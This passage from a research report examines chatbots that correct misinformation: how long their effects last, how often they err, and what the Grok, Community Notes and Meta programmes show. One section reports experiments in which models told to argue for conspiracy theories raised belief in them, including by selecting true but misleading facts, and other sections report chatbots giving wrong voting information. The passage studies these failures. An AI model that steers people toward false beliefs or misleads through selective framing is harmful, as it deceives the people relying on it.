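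Trust also differs between countries. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Chinese participants viewed AI more positively than Americans did and believed fewer conspiracy theories about it, which the researchers attribute to lower concern about privacy. Jaidka and colleagues describe trust in institutions as substantially higher in Singapore than in the United States or India.

The same chatbot would not necessarily persuade more people in China or Singapore than in the United States, even if people there trust AI more. Within one country, people who trust AI may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as being less committed to their theories. To test this, researchers would have to run the same dialogue in several countries and measure trust beforehand.

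The institution behind a chatbot could matter as much as the technology. Parents in the Chinese trial heard about the study from their children's class teachers, and the chatbot's information came from health authorities. This approach might work less well where people distrust the government. It would also be unsuitable for some political claims, since official sources can be wrong or misleading. Ronzani notes that fact-checkers in authoritarian countries face legal and political limits on challenging the state's account of events, and a chatbot that uses only official sources wouldn't contradict that account.

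### Messaging apps may change who sees a correction

Jaidka and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of India's English-speaking online news users used WhatsApp. In a private WhatsApp group, only the members see a false claim, so one of them has to doubt it enough to ask a chatbot. On an open platform, a company or fact-checker can see the claim and attach a correction. A chatbot could therefore be as persuasive on WhatsApp as on an open platform but reach fewer of the people who believe the claim.

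The Nigerian fact-checking organisation Dubawa has a chatbot that depends on people asking in this way. It prioritises published fact-checks when other trusted media contradict them. Dubawa reports that the chatbot answered over 1,100 requests from more than 250 people after its full launch in May 2024, a tiny share of Nigeria's population of over 200 million.

Messages on these apps also come from people the reader knows. Ronzani describes a study by Pasquetto and colleagues (2022) in which WhatsApp users were more likely to share a correction if it came from a close contact or someone on their own political side. Audio corrections got more engagement than text or images. Both results concern sharing and engagement, so they don't show that a voice message from someone the reader knows changes beliefs more than a chatbot's correction does.

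People might also keep hearing a rumour in a family group after the chatbot has corrected it, which could make the correction fade sooner than it did among Americans in an online survey. This is speculation, because no trial has randomly assigned people to receive the same chatbot correction through different channels. The trials in China, Kenya and Nigeria show only that a chatbot can have some effect through a messaging app or social network.

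Unfamiliar technology is another possible obstacle. Ronzani describes a game meant to teach people in rural India to resist misinformation. It had no significant effect, perhaps because few of them were used to digital games. A chatbot in an app people already use may be easier. In the Chinese trial, 79% of rural parents used the chatbot, compared with 80% of parents in Shanghai, although some rural parents had trouble connecting.

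### Why a test that finds no difference can miss a large one

Of the researchers here, only Jaidka and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's effect fades differently across countries. They found no significant difference (p = .77) and took this to rule out real differences.

A test for differences between countries can rule out only differences large enough for it to detect. If a trial splits its participants equally between two countries, each country's estimate uses half the people, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the overall estimate. Subtracting one country's estimate from the other's multiplies the error by about 1.4 again. The difference between the countries therefore has twice the standard error of the overall effect, and estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people.

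The problem is worse with three countries. The p-value for the chatbot's decline in all three together implies a standard error of about 0.06 points. If each country supplied a third of the participants, the standard error for a difference between any two would be about 0.14. A direct comparison would then miss a true difference of 0.28 points about half the time, even though that is several times the chatbot's immediate gain. The result is compatible with the effect fading equally in all three countries, and also with it lasting in one and disappearing in another.

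A correction that has a significant effect in one country but not in another does not necessarily work better in the first. All or most of the corrections significantly reduced people's willingness to share false claims in India and Singapore, but none did in the United States. Jaidka and colleagues therefore describe the immediate effects as sensitive to context. To support that, they would need to show that the effect in the United States was significantly smaller than in the other two countries.

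Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to the countries themselves. The American survey took place in the last weeks of the 2024 presidential campaign, and the Indian and Singaporean surveys in early 2025. More than a third of American participants were 65 or older, while 40% of Indian participants were between 25 and 34. Indian participants saw only two or three of the six items, and at least one item in Singapore was specific to that country.

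A better trial would use the same claims in each country, in the local language and at about the same time, with participants of similar ages. It would also need far more people. By Lehr's rule, detecting a difference of d = 0.17 between the effects in two countries would take about 4,400 people at follow-up, compared with 1,100 to detect a difference of that size between two groups.

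## What happens when the chatbot is wrong

In most trials of debunking dialogues, the claims are false and the researchers tell the model to argue against them. Members of the public will also ask a chatbot about true claims, which it has to distinguish from false ones. If it persuades someone to give up a true belief, the harm could last as long as the benefit of a good correction.

A corrector is truth-tracking if it calls false claims false and true claims true. Its persuasiveness is how far people move towards its verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. A chatbot that argued against every claim could be persuasive without being truth-tracking. For example, it might lower by 15 points both one person's belief in the myth that we use only 10% of our brains and another person's belief in the true claim that the brain uses 20% of the body's energy. In a trial that included only myths,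 this chatbot would look excellent.

Two rates describe how well a chatbot tracks the truth. The detection rate, s, is the share of false claims that the chatbot calls false. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of true claims that it calls false. Both rates are 100% for a chatbot that argues against everything.

### An early ChatGPT as a fact-checker

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) measured separately how right and wrong verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5 affected people's beliefs. That model is long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it separates the two effects.

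In March 2023 the researchers asked ChatGPT whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false (90%) and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it called four false (20%) and three true, and was unsure about 13 (65%). With so few headlines, the real share of true headlines it would call false could be from about 6% to 44%.

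The researchers then showed the headlines to Americans, some of whom saw ChatGPT's answer below each one. Among people who always saw the answers, discernment (the gap between the shares of true and false headlines they believed) was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, with a confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher. Letting people choose whether to see the answers made almost no difference.

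ChatGPT's wrong and uncertain answers made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief in the four true headlines that it had called false dropped by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. When it correctly called headlines false, belief in them didn't change significantly, perhaps because few people had believed them to begin with.

Human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. But the comparison favours the human side, because one of the researchers wrote the fact-checks and every one began with a clear, correct verdict. The researchers also added the human fact-check group a year later, at reviewers' request, and compared it with the control group from 2023. The result shows that clear, correct verdicts help, but not that a person would do better than a model that made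 equally few mistakes.

### Weighing the harm against the gain

A simple formula shows when a chatbot with a given error rate does more good than harm. Suppose that a share p of the claims people ask about is false. Whenever the chatbot calls a claim false, belief in it falls by e points, whether the verdict is right or wrong, and a share r of that fall lasts. Averaged over all claims, the lasting net gain is:

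net gain = r · e · (p·s − (1 − p)·f)

At ChatGPT 3.5's rates (s = 0.9 and f = 0.2), if 50 of 100 claims are false, the chatbot rightly lowers belief in 45 claims and wrongly lowers it in 10, for a net gain of 0.35·r·e. If only 10 are false, it rightly lowers belief in 9 and wrongly lowers it in 18, for a net loss of 0.09·r·e. The gains and losses cancel out when the share of false claims is f ÷ (s + f), or about 18%.

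When corrections last longer, wrong verdicts do more harm and right ones do more good. Longer-lasting corrections are therefore an improvement only if the chatbot was already doing more good than harm. If each verdict moves belief by 10 points and 40% of that change lasts, the loss in the second case is 0.36 points per claim. If 80% lasts, the loss doubles to 0.72.

The table gives the net gain as a multiple of r·e for three correctors:

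| Corrector | 90% of claims false | 50% false | 10% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5's rates (s = 0.9, f = 0.2) | +0.79 | +0.35 | −0.09 |
| Fewer false alarms (s = 0.9, f = 0.02) | +0.81 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Always "false" (s = 1, f = 1) | +0.80 | 0 | −0.80 |

When nearly all the claims are false, the three are almost impossible to tell apart. Professional fact-checkers work under roughly those conditions because they look for claims that seem doubtful. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8% of the verdicts on 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations were "true". Fact-checkers therefore have few chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

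A chatbot that answers whatever people ask has no such filter. According to *Fact-check?*, about half the posts users asked the chatbot Grok about were accurate, so p is near 0.5 for such a service. At that level, even ChatGPT 3.5's rates would give a clear gain. A tool that attached a verdict to every post in a news feed would probably check far more true claims than false ones, so its false-alarm rate would matter much more.

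The formula leaves out "true" verdicts. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly called 15% of the true headlines true. If each of those verdicts had raised belief by e, the loss when 10% of claims are false would turn into a gain of about 0.05·r·e. In the experiment, these verdicts did not significantly raise belief in the headlines, but they did make people more willing to share them.

The estimated loss of 0.09 also assumes that wrong verdicts persuade people as much as right ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, some made with AI advice and some without, on subjects from skin cancer to the truth of headlines. When the AI disagreed with someone, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. If wrong corrections were weaker in the same proportion, the loss would shrink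 to about 0.02. But in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, wrong "false" verdicts moved belief more than right ones did, so wrong verdicts could be either less or more persuasive than the estimate assumes.

Wrong corrections could also fade sooner than accurate ones. If a chatbot talks someone out of a true belief, they may keep seeing evidence for that belief in the news, which would gradually undo the mistake. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out.

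### Models that argue for conspiracy theories

Four experiments by Costello and colleagues provide the best evidence on how strongly a model can push people towards a false belief. The researchers told models to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. A check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief in the theory started at 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. With the ordinary GPT-4o, the rise was 11.9 points and the fall was 12.9.

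Before the misled participants left, the researchers told them what had happened, and a model rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, belief ended 3.2 points below where it started.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. The correction came within minutes, participants learned that the AI had deceived them, and the second model addressed the specific false claims they had heard. People misled by a chatbot at home will rarely get any of that. The correction more than undid the harm, but people who were misled and then corrected still believed their theory more than people who had the debunking dialogue from the start, whose belief fell by 12.1 points.

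The researchers had to correct everyone straight away, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. GPT-4o's arguments about British politics still had more than a third of their effect after a month, so there is no reason to assume that the effect of a bad argument fades quickly.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

In the first two experiments, average belief showed no sign that the model argued better for true conclusions, even though more and stronger evidence supports them. Participants rated its arguments as somewhat stronger when it promoted the theory, and said that it told them more they hadn't heard before. They had no practical way to check its facts during the conversation.

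Debunking had a larger effect than promotion on other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory. After a debunking dialogue, the share who would publicly post in favour of the theory dropped by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 promoted the theory, that share rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may need to be surer of a theory to endorse it publicly than to believe it privately.

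A larger advantage appeared in the third experiment, when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then raised belief by 4.6 points, down from 11.9, but lowered it by 11.0, almost the same as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not, and it often argued against the theory once it began setting out the facts.

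Belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. A model can mislead with true facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context. For example, it could list the security failures before an assassination attempt without mentioning how common such failures are.

Among the newer models told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

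Any advantage the truth has in these dialogues therefore seems to come mostly from the model and its instructions, and much less from people's ability to recognise a bad argument. This matters for correction services, which often tell the model in advance what to conclude. A model told to debunk a rumour that turns out to be true might do so persuasively. These experiments included too few true theories to show how persuasively, but the third experiment suggests that a model restricted to accurate arguments would do less damage and would sometimes contradict its instructions.

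### How often current chatbots are wrong

Chatbots have improved greatly since ChatGPT 3.5, and the popular ones can now search the web. In tests from 2026, they rejected most false claims about politics.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) describe how in June they asked six chatbots leading questions based on false or misleading claims about elections in ten American states. The chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of their English answers and endorsed it in about 1%. They did best on allegations of past fraud, which journalists had covered heavily, and worse on vaguer worries such as the security of voting machines.

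NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots on newer stories. NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. One was that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

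A chatbot can also reach the right conclusion but get facts wrong along the way. In the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice described a test in which chatbots disputed every election conspiracy theory, even under repeated pressure. Yet one in three responses contained a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations. Norden thinks such mistakes could undermine the correction. They might also make its effect fade sooner, if someone later discovers the error and rejects the whole argument.

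All three tests used only false or misleading claims, so they measure how often a chatbot catches such claims but not how often it rejects true ones. A chatbot that argued against every claim would have scored 100%. If half the claims are true, a chatbot with a detection rate of about 0.9 does net harm only if it rejects 90% of the true ones, which is very unlikely. If 90% of the claims are true, it does net harm by rejecting just one true claim in ten.

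De la Fuente and colleagues tested six chatbots on questions about how to vote, which gives some idea of how chatbots handle ordinary facts. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 12% were wrong or outdated, and most of the rest left out something a voter might need. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%, and all six chatbots did worse in Spanish. Many errors came from recent changes in the rules. Every chatbot said, in at least one of the two languages, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a postal ballot just because its envelope had a missing or wrong date, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. The researchers chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the error rate is probably lower elsewhere.

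Even among those ten states, the share of wrong or outdated answers ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio. For Arizona, every chatbot except Gemini gave an outdated deadline for fixing a signature that officials could not verify. The researchers used developer interfaces for five of the six chatbots. These interfaces may lack safeguards that the companies build into their public apps, so voters might see somewhat different answers.

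States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) is more favourable. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of Google AI's answers to voters' questions and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. A few months later, the researchers found no factual errors in 402 responses. Part of the improvement may be because Google had begun answering many of the questions with only a list of links, which makes few claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's answers were often incomplete, and 89% of its lists of candidates for governor left out at least one candidate.

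Other tests give much higher figures:

- Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error.
- Demos, a British think tank, found misinformation in answers to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, including invented scandals, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*.
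- Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. That is the highest rate, not the average.
- For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers about the news in 2025. Almost half had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major problems with accuracy.

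Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted. The broadcasters' figure of almost half includes poor sourcing and missing context. A long answer also has more chances to contain an error than a short one, and there are fewer good sources on a single constituency than on a national controversy. In at least one repeated comparison, the part of the EBU and BBC study that the BBC had run before, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%.

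An answer with a mistake can still leave the reader better informed. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports little evidence that using chatbots to learn about politics around a general election made people less informed.

### How often fact-checkers are wrong

Nobody has published a comparable error rate for human fact-checks, but researchers have found that fact-checkers almost always agree with one another on clear verdicts.

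*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared 22,349 articles by the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. According to *FACTors* (2025), their ratings differed for 228 of these, but the two sites use different scales. After the researchers adjusted for that, only one pair of verdicts conflicted. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated statements by Donald Trump. The two never disagreed on whether a statement was basically true or false, but agreed only moderately on how deceptive it was.

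*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at Twitter posts that users had replied to with links to fact-checks. When a post had several links, the verdicts agreed 97.9% of the time on average. Some links may have led to the same article, which would inflate the figure.

Two fact-checkers can agree and both be wrong, especially if they rely on an expert consensus that later weakens, as it did on whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. The claims that several organisations check may also be the most blatant, on which agreement is easiest. *Fact checking*, an archived encyclopaedia article, summarises an older study by Chloe Lim, which found only 77 statements that both PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker had rated. They gave the same rating to 49, a close one to 22 and a clearly different one to six.

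Comparing one conflict in 749 with a 36% or 45% failure rate for chatbots would be misleading, because the first figure counts only contradictory verdicts while the others count any serious error in an answer. The gap is much smaller on verdicts alone, since chatbots refute most well-known false claims. If journalists graded published fact-checks by the criteria they used for the chatbots, they would surely find some errors and weak sources there too.

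Fact-checkers seem to be more consistent than chatbots. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the same chatbot sometimes got a rule right in one answer and wrong in another. When they asked directly about the identification digits on Utah's postal ballots, 10 of 12 answers explained that a ballot without them could still count if the signature matched. When the digits came up in answers to broader questions, only 4 of 9 explained this. Chatbot users can therefore learn different things depending on how they phrase the question, while a mistaken fact-check gives every reader the same wrong verdict.

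## Choosing and running a correction service

Health agencies, platforms and fact-checking organisations can publish a written correction, run a general chatbot, or run a chatbot that draws on published fact-checks. In direct comparisons, neither chatbot corrections nor good written ones have clearly lasted longer. The choice therefore depends heavily on how many people will use each option and how often it will be wrong.

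### Reach can matter more than persuasiveness

All the figures in this example are invented. A health agency tells people about a page that corrects a vaccine myth, and 20% of the people it reaches read the page. Their belief falls by 10 points on average, and 45% of that effect remains two months later. Averaged over everyone the agency reached, including those who ignored the page, the lasting gain is:

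0.20 × 10 × 0.45 = 0.9 points

If the agency invites the same people to talk to a chatbot instead, belief falls by 14 points among those who do, and 55% of the effect remains. But only 3% of people use it:

0.03 × 14 × 0.55 = 0.23 points

The chatbot's lasting effect is 7.7 points per user, compared with 4.5 per reader of the page. About 12% of people would need to use the chatbot for it to match the page's overall effect of 0.9 points (0.9 ÷ 7.7).

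The agency could get more people to use the chatbot by putting it where they already ask questions, such as the app parents use to book vaccinations. If 30% of the app's users ask the chatbot about the myth, the gain is 2.3 points per person, more than twice the page's gain.

But people who ask the app may already doubt the myth, which leaves less belief to correct. If their belief falls by only 5 points, the gain is 0.8 points and the page is slightly better again. The app may also reach fewer people than the agency's campaign. If 20,000 app users gain 2.3 points each, their total gain is about half that of 100,000 people who gain 0.9 points each.

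Real-world use varies widely. In the Chinese school trial, about 80% of parents used a chatbot they heard about through their children's teachers, while most visitors to debunkbot.com left without finishing a conversation. An agency could therefore learn a lot from a short pilot that measures use before it pays for a full service.

An agency that already has a good web page has less reason to build a chatbot. Guntuku, senior author of the three-country HPV trial, says in Scheffler's article that chatbots "should not be assumed to outperform existing tools" just because they are newer. Staff can also check every word of a page before anyone reads it. A chatbot makes more sense when people have many different questions, and the agency can put it at the bottom of the page for readers who still have questions.

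### Drawing on published fact-checks

A chatbot that answers from its training and a web search can cover almost any claim. One that draws on published fact-checks covers fewer claims, but people have already researched them.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They concluded that models need selected evidence to be reliable, even if they can reason at length and search the web. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* likewise calls a curated database the most promising approach to automated fact-checking. It warns that models could do worse on breaking news, because most of the tested claims predated the test.

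A trial by Full Fact (2026) shows how much a new fact-check can improve models' answers. From February, its staff asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims just before publishing articles on them, and again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 33 major errors before publication and six after. For example, several models described an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, but all of them answered correctly once the article was out. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown.

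Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact had already published its articles on those claims, so the retest doesn't show what answers people would have got from the website before the articles came out.

Models sometimes still gave wrong answers after a fact-check was published. Two Gemini models kept saying that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission was real. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor. A correction service should therefore give the model the relevant fact-check directly instead of relying on a web search to find it.

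### Which claims to answer

A new service could start with claims that its staff or partners have already checked, then add subjects with well-established sources, such as vaccine side effects.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) provides some evidence on which subjects suit a model. Li and Bakker tested an AI writer on Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts. X displays a note only if volunteers who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The AI's notes did especially well against human-written notes on health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. In Full Fact's trial, most errors involved pictures or videos, so people should check those cases.

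The chatbot also needs a rule for when to reply that there isn't enough evidence yet. A simple one is to give a verdict only if it can link to a source that supports that verdict. Hours after a shooting, for example, it might reply that police have not named a suspect, that the circulating photograph has no confirmed origin, and that staff will update the answer.

According to *Fact-check?*, Grok, the chatbot built into X, named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of its answers to requests for verification. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

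X's own AI note writer leaves posts without a note much more often. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that it can skip a post if the post needs no context or it can't find good enough sources. Other models then screen its drafts. In the largest group of posts, it drafted notes for about two-thirds of those that passed an initial filter, but submitted notes for only 8%. However, much of this screening predicts whether volunteers will like a note, not whether it is true.

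The service should also be able to confirm true claims, since about half the posts people ask Grok about are accurate. A parent who asks whether teenagers sometimes faint after an HPV vaccination should get a yes, with an explanation of why the clinic asks them to sit down afterwards. Community Notes can't do this publicly, because X's rules prevent it from displaying notes that support a post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on posts that people had asked Grok about, and none could be shown. Human fact-checkers can confirm true claims. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or no, gave a verdict of "true" 73.7% of the time in one dataset.

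### Disclosure and reminders

The service should tell people at the start that they are talking to an AI. This may make the corrections less effective, since a human label nearly doubled the effect of one debunking dialogue, but most experiments found little or no difference. Pretending to be human could damage trust in the organisation's other work if people found out.

The brand of AI can also affect how people react to a fact-check. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but found no such split for Perplexity, another AI tool. A useful label would identify the answer as written by AI, the organisation responsible for it and the source of the fact-check it used. The name of the model can go on a page about how the service works.

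Reminders helped people retain corrections for up to two weeks in one experiment. In the invented example, raising the chatbot's retention from 55% to 70% would increase its gain from 0.23 to 0.29 points per person. Doubling its use to 6% would increase the gain to 0.46, so a service with few users should work on increasing use first. For the page, raising retention from 45% to 60% would add 0.3 points, more than the chatbot's original gain.

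An agency usually doesn't know who has read a page, so it can't easily remind those readers of the correction. A messaging app makes this easier because users can agree to receive reminders in the chat. The first reminder should probably arrive within a week, since a typical fact-check seems to lose about half its effect by then.

### When a person should review an answer

Staff can't approve every reply in a live conversation, but they can write or approve the main answer to each common claim in advance and let the model adapt it to the person's question.

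Some questions should go to a person before the chatbot gives any verdict. These include accusations against named people, decisions about someone's own medical treatment, disputed voting rules, and new claims that are spreading quickly but nobody has checked. The chatbot can tell the user that a staff member will reply, and when. Staff should also read a random sample of the other conversations every week, because users won't notice every error.

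Having staff review questions takes time that many organisations don't have. If a service received 500 questions a day and sent 10% of them to staff, at six minutes each, the reviews alone would take five hours a day.

X has had a similar problem with Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when a volunteer challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed Collaborative Notes less often than notes written entirely by people or entirely by AI, largely because too few volunteers took part.

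### Grok's fact-checks on X

Grok is the largest public example of a chatbot available where people already ask questions. Users tag it in a reply to a post, often with "is this true?", and it answers in public. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Grok's service was still running in October 2026, although X limited its replies to paying subscribers at busy times.

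Most Grok replies on X reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X, of which 17.8% were requests for verification. The median reply got 44 views, and 76.8% of users asked Grok something only once.

A Community Note can reach everyone who sees the post after the note appears, but most posts never get one. Of the posts people questioned in early 2026, only 3.3% had a displayed note. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

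Suppose, using invented figures, that a typical questioned post gets 100,000 views, ten people ask Grok about it, and any note appears after 80% of the views. Grok's replies would together get about 440 views. A displayed note would get up to 20,000, but so few posts have one that the average across all questioned posts would be at most 660. The two systems might therefore reach similar numbers of people overall, though notes would appear on far fewer posts.

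Grok's verdicts match those of professional fact-checkers only moderately well. In Renault and colleagues' first sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* describes a later version of the study with 188 posts, where these figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, so Grok agreed with fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another.

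Fact-checkers agree far more often on their published verdicts. They choose claims partly because they can check them, whereas X users ask about all sorts of posts, including ones that mix facts with opinion. The later figures are also for Grok 3, now an old model.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by these chatbots changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. The studies of everyday use did not measure whether people believed Grok's answers, so they can't show whether Grok corrects beliefs on X or how long any corrections last.

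### Community Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs propose Community Notes since September 2025. Their share of the notes shown to the public rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. By May 2026, eight AI writers wrote 50.3% of them. In June, X's own AI writer alone produced 52%, according to Miller and colleagues.

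Volunteers still decide which notes X displays. They can see that an AI wrote a note, and this doesn't seem to put them off. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes by their AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Volunteers on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes higher, though the gap was smallest on the right. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human notes, but the AI's notes usually arrived later and so had less time to collect ratings.

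AI writers seem to have added corrections that people would not have written. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a person.

Human participation may be falling, though. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou in which volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after X added Grok than expected from earlier trends. The timing suggests that Grok replaced some of their work, but other changes on X could have contributed.

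Coverage remains poor even with the extra notes. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

When notes do appear on misleading posts, they reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a post received a note. This is good field evidence about sharing, but it doesn't show whether readers still reject the claim a month later.

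### Meta's move away from fact-checkers

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. On 9 September 2026 it said it had begun testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there. It gave no date for replacing them, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Fact-checking continues in those countries during the test, and the public can't yet see the notes.

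Meta says that more than 200 million Americans saw a Community Note in July 2026. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares the 50,000 notes published in the United States in a year and a half with the 49 million items that carried fact-checkers' labels in the European Union in 2025. The most likely reason for the gap is that Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto other posts that make the same claim, whereas each note applies to one post.

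A Meta spokesperson told Mantzarlis that the company now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the old programme (*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the European figures unless Meta left out the copied labels.

The notes also cover different claims. Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that volunteers did correct politicians during the midterms, but that some of their notes were not really fact-checks.

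A platform that wants many people to see each correction has a strong reason to keep matching copies of the false post to it, whoever writes the correction. If a fact-checker's article appears on 1,000 copies of a post, one day's work can reach far more people than a chatbot that responds only to questions. Any mistake would spread just as widely, so a person should check the original verdict and a sample of the matches.

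### Chatbots on messaging apps

Fact-checkers' own chatbots on messaging apps operate on a much smaller scale. Dubawa's chatbot in Nigeria has had a few hundred users, who made about four requests each on average, so some evidently came back. Dubawa has not shown whether the answers changed what users believed.

A small service like this can still be useful because it shows staff which rumours are circulating in private groups. If 30 people ask about the same voice message in a day, the fact-checkers can publish an article and a short recording for users to forward. These may then reach many more people than the chatbot does.

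### What happens if there are fewer fact-checks

Chatbots and crowdsourced notes both depend on professional fact-checkers. The Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es reports in *Fact-checking works* (2026) that fact-checkers' articles were the third most cited source in Community Notes on X in 2024, and that notes linking to them were more likely to win agreement. Maldita.es has an interest in this result. But Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, objected to the Latin American plan partly because notes often rely on fact-checks.

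The number of fact-checking projects has barely changed so far. *Verificación colaborativa en X* (Cantón-Correa and Moreno, 2026) cites 443 active projects in 2025, and the Duke Reporters' Lab's 2026 census counted 437. These totals could hide larger cuts, because an organisation that loses half its staff still counts as one project. Meta pays its fact-checking partners, so those in Latin America would lose income if it ended the programme there.

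As an invented example, suppose a chatbot is right about 95% of claims that have a published fact-check and 70% of those that don't. If fact-checks cover 60% of the claims it is asked about, it is wrong 15% of the time. If coverage drops to 30%, it is wrong 22.5% of the time, although the model itself is no worse. Accuracy would probably fall first on new and local rumours, because older fact-checks would remain online. Better models may narrow the gap between checked and unchecked claims by finding original documents themselves.

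Models' errors would also become harder to notice. Researchers commonly test models against fact-checkers' verdicts, so fewer verdicts would mean fewer recent claims with a reliable answer to test against.

An organisation that builds a chatbot on other people's fact-checks should budget for the fact-checkers' work, for example by paying them for each claim they check. It should also link to their articles, because fact-checkers need readers to raise money, and a chatbot that gives the whole answer could take those readers away.

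### What to monitor

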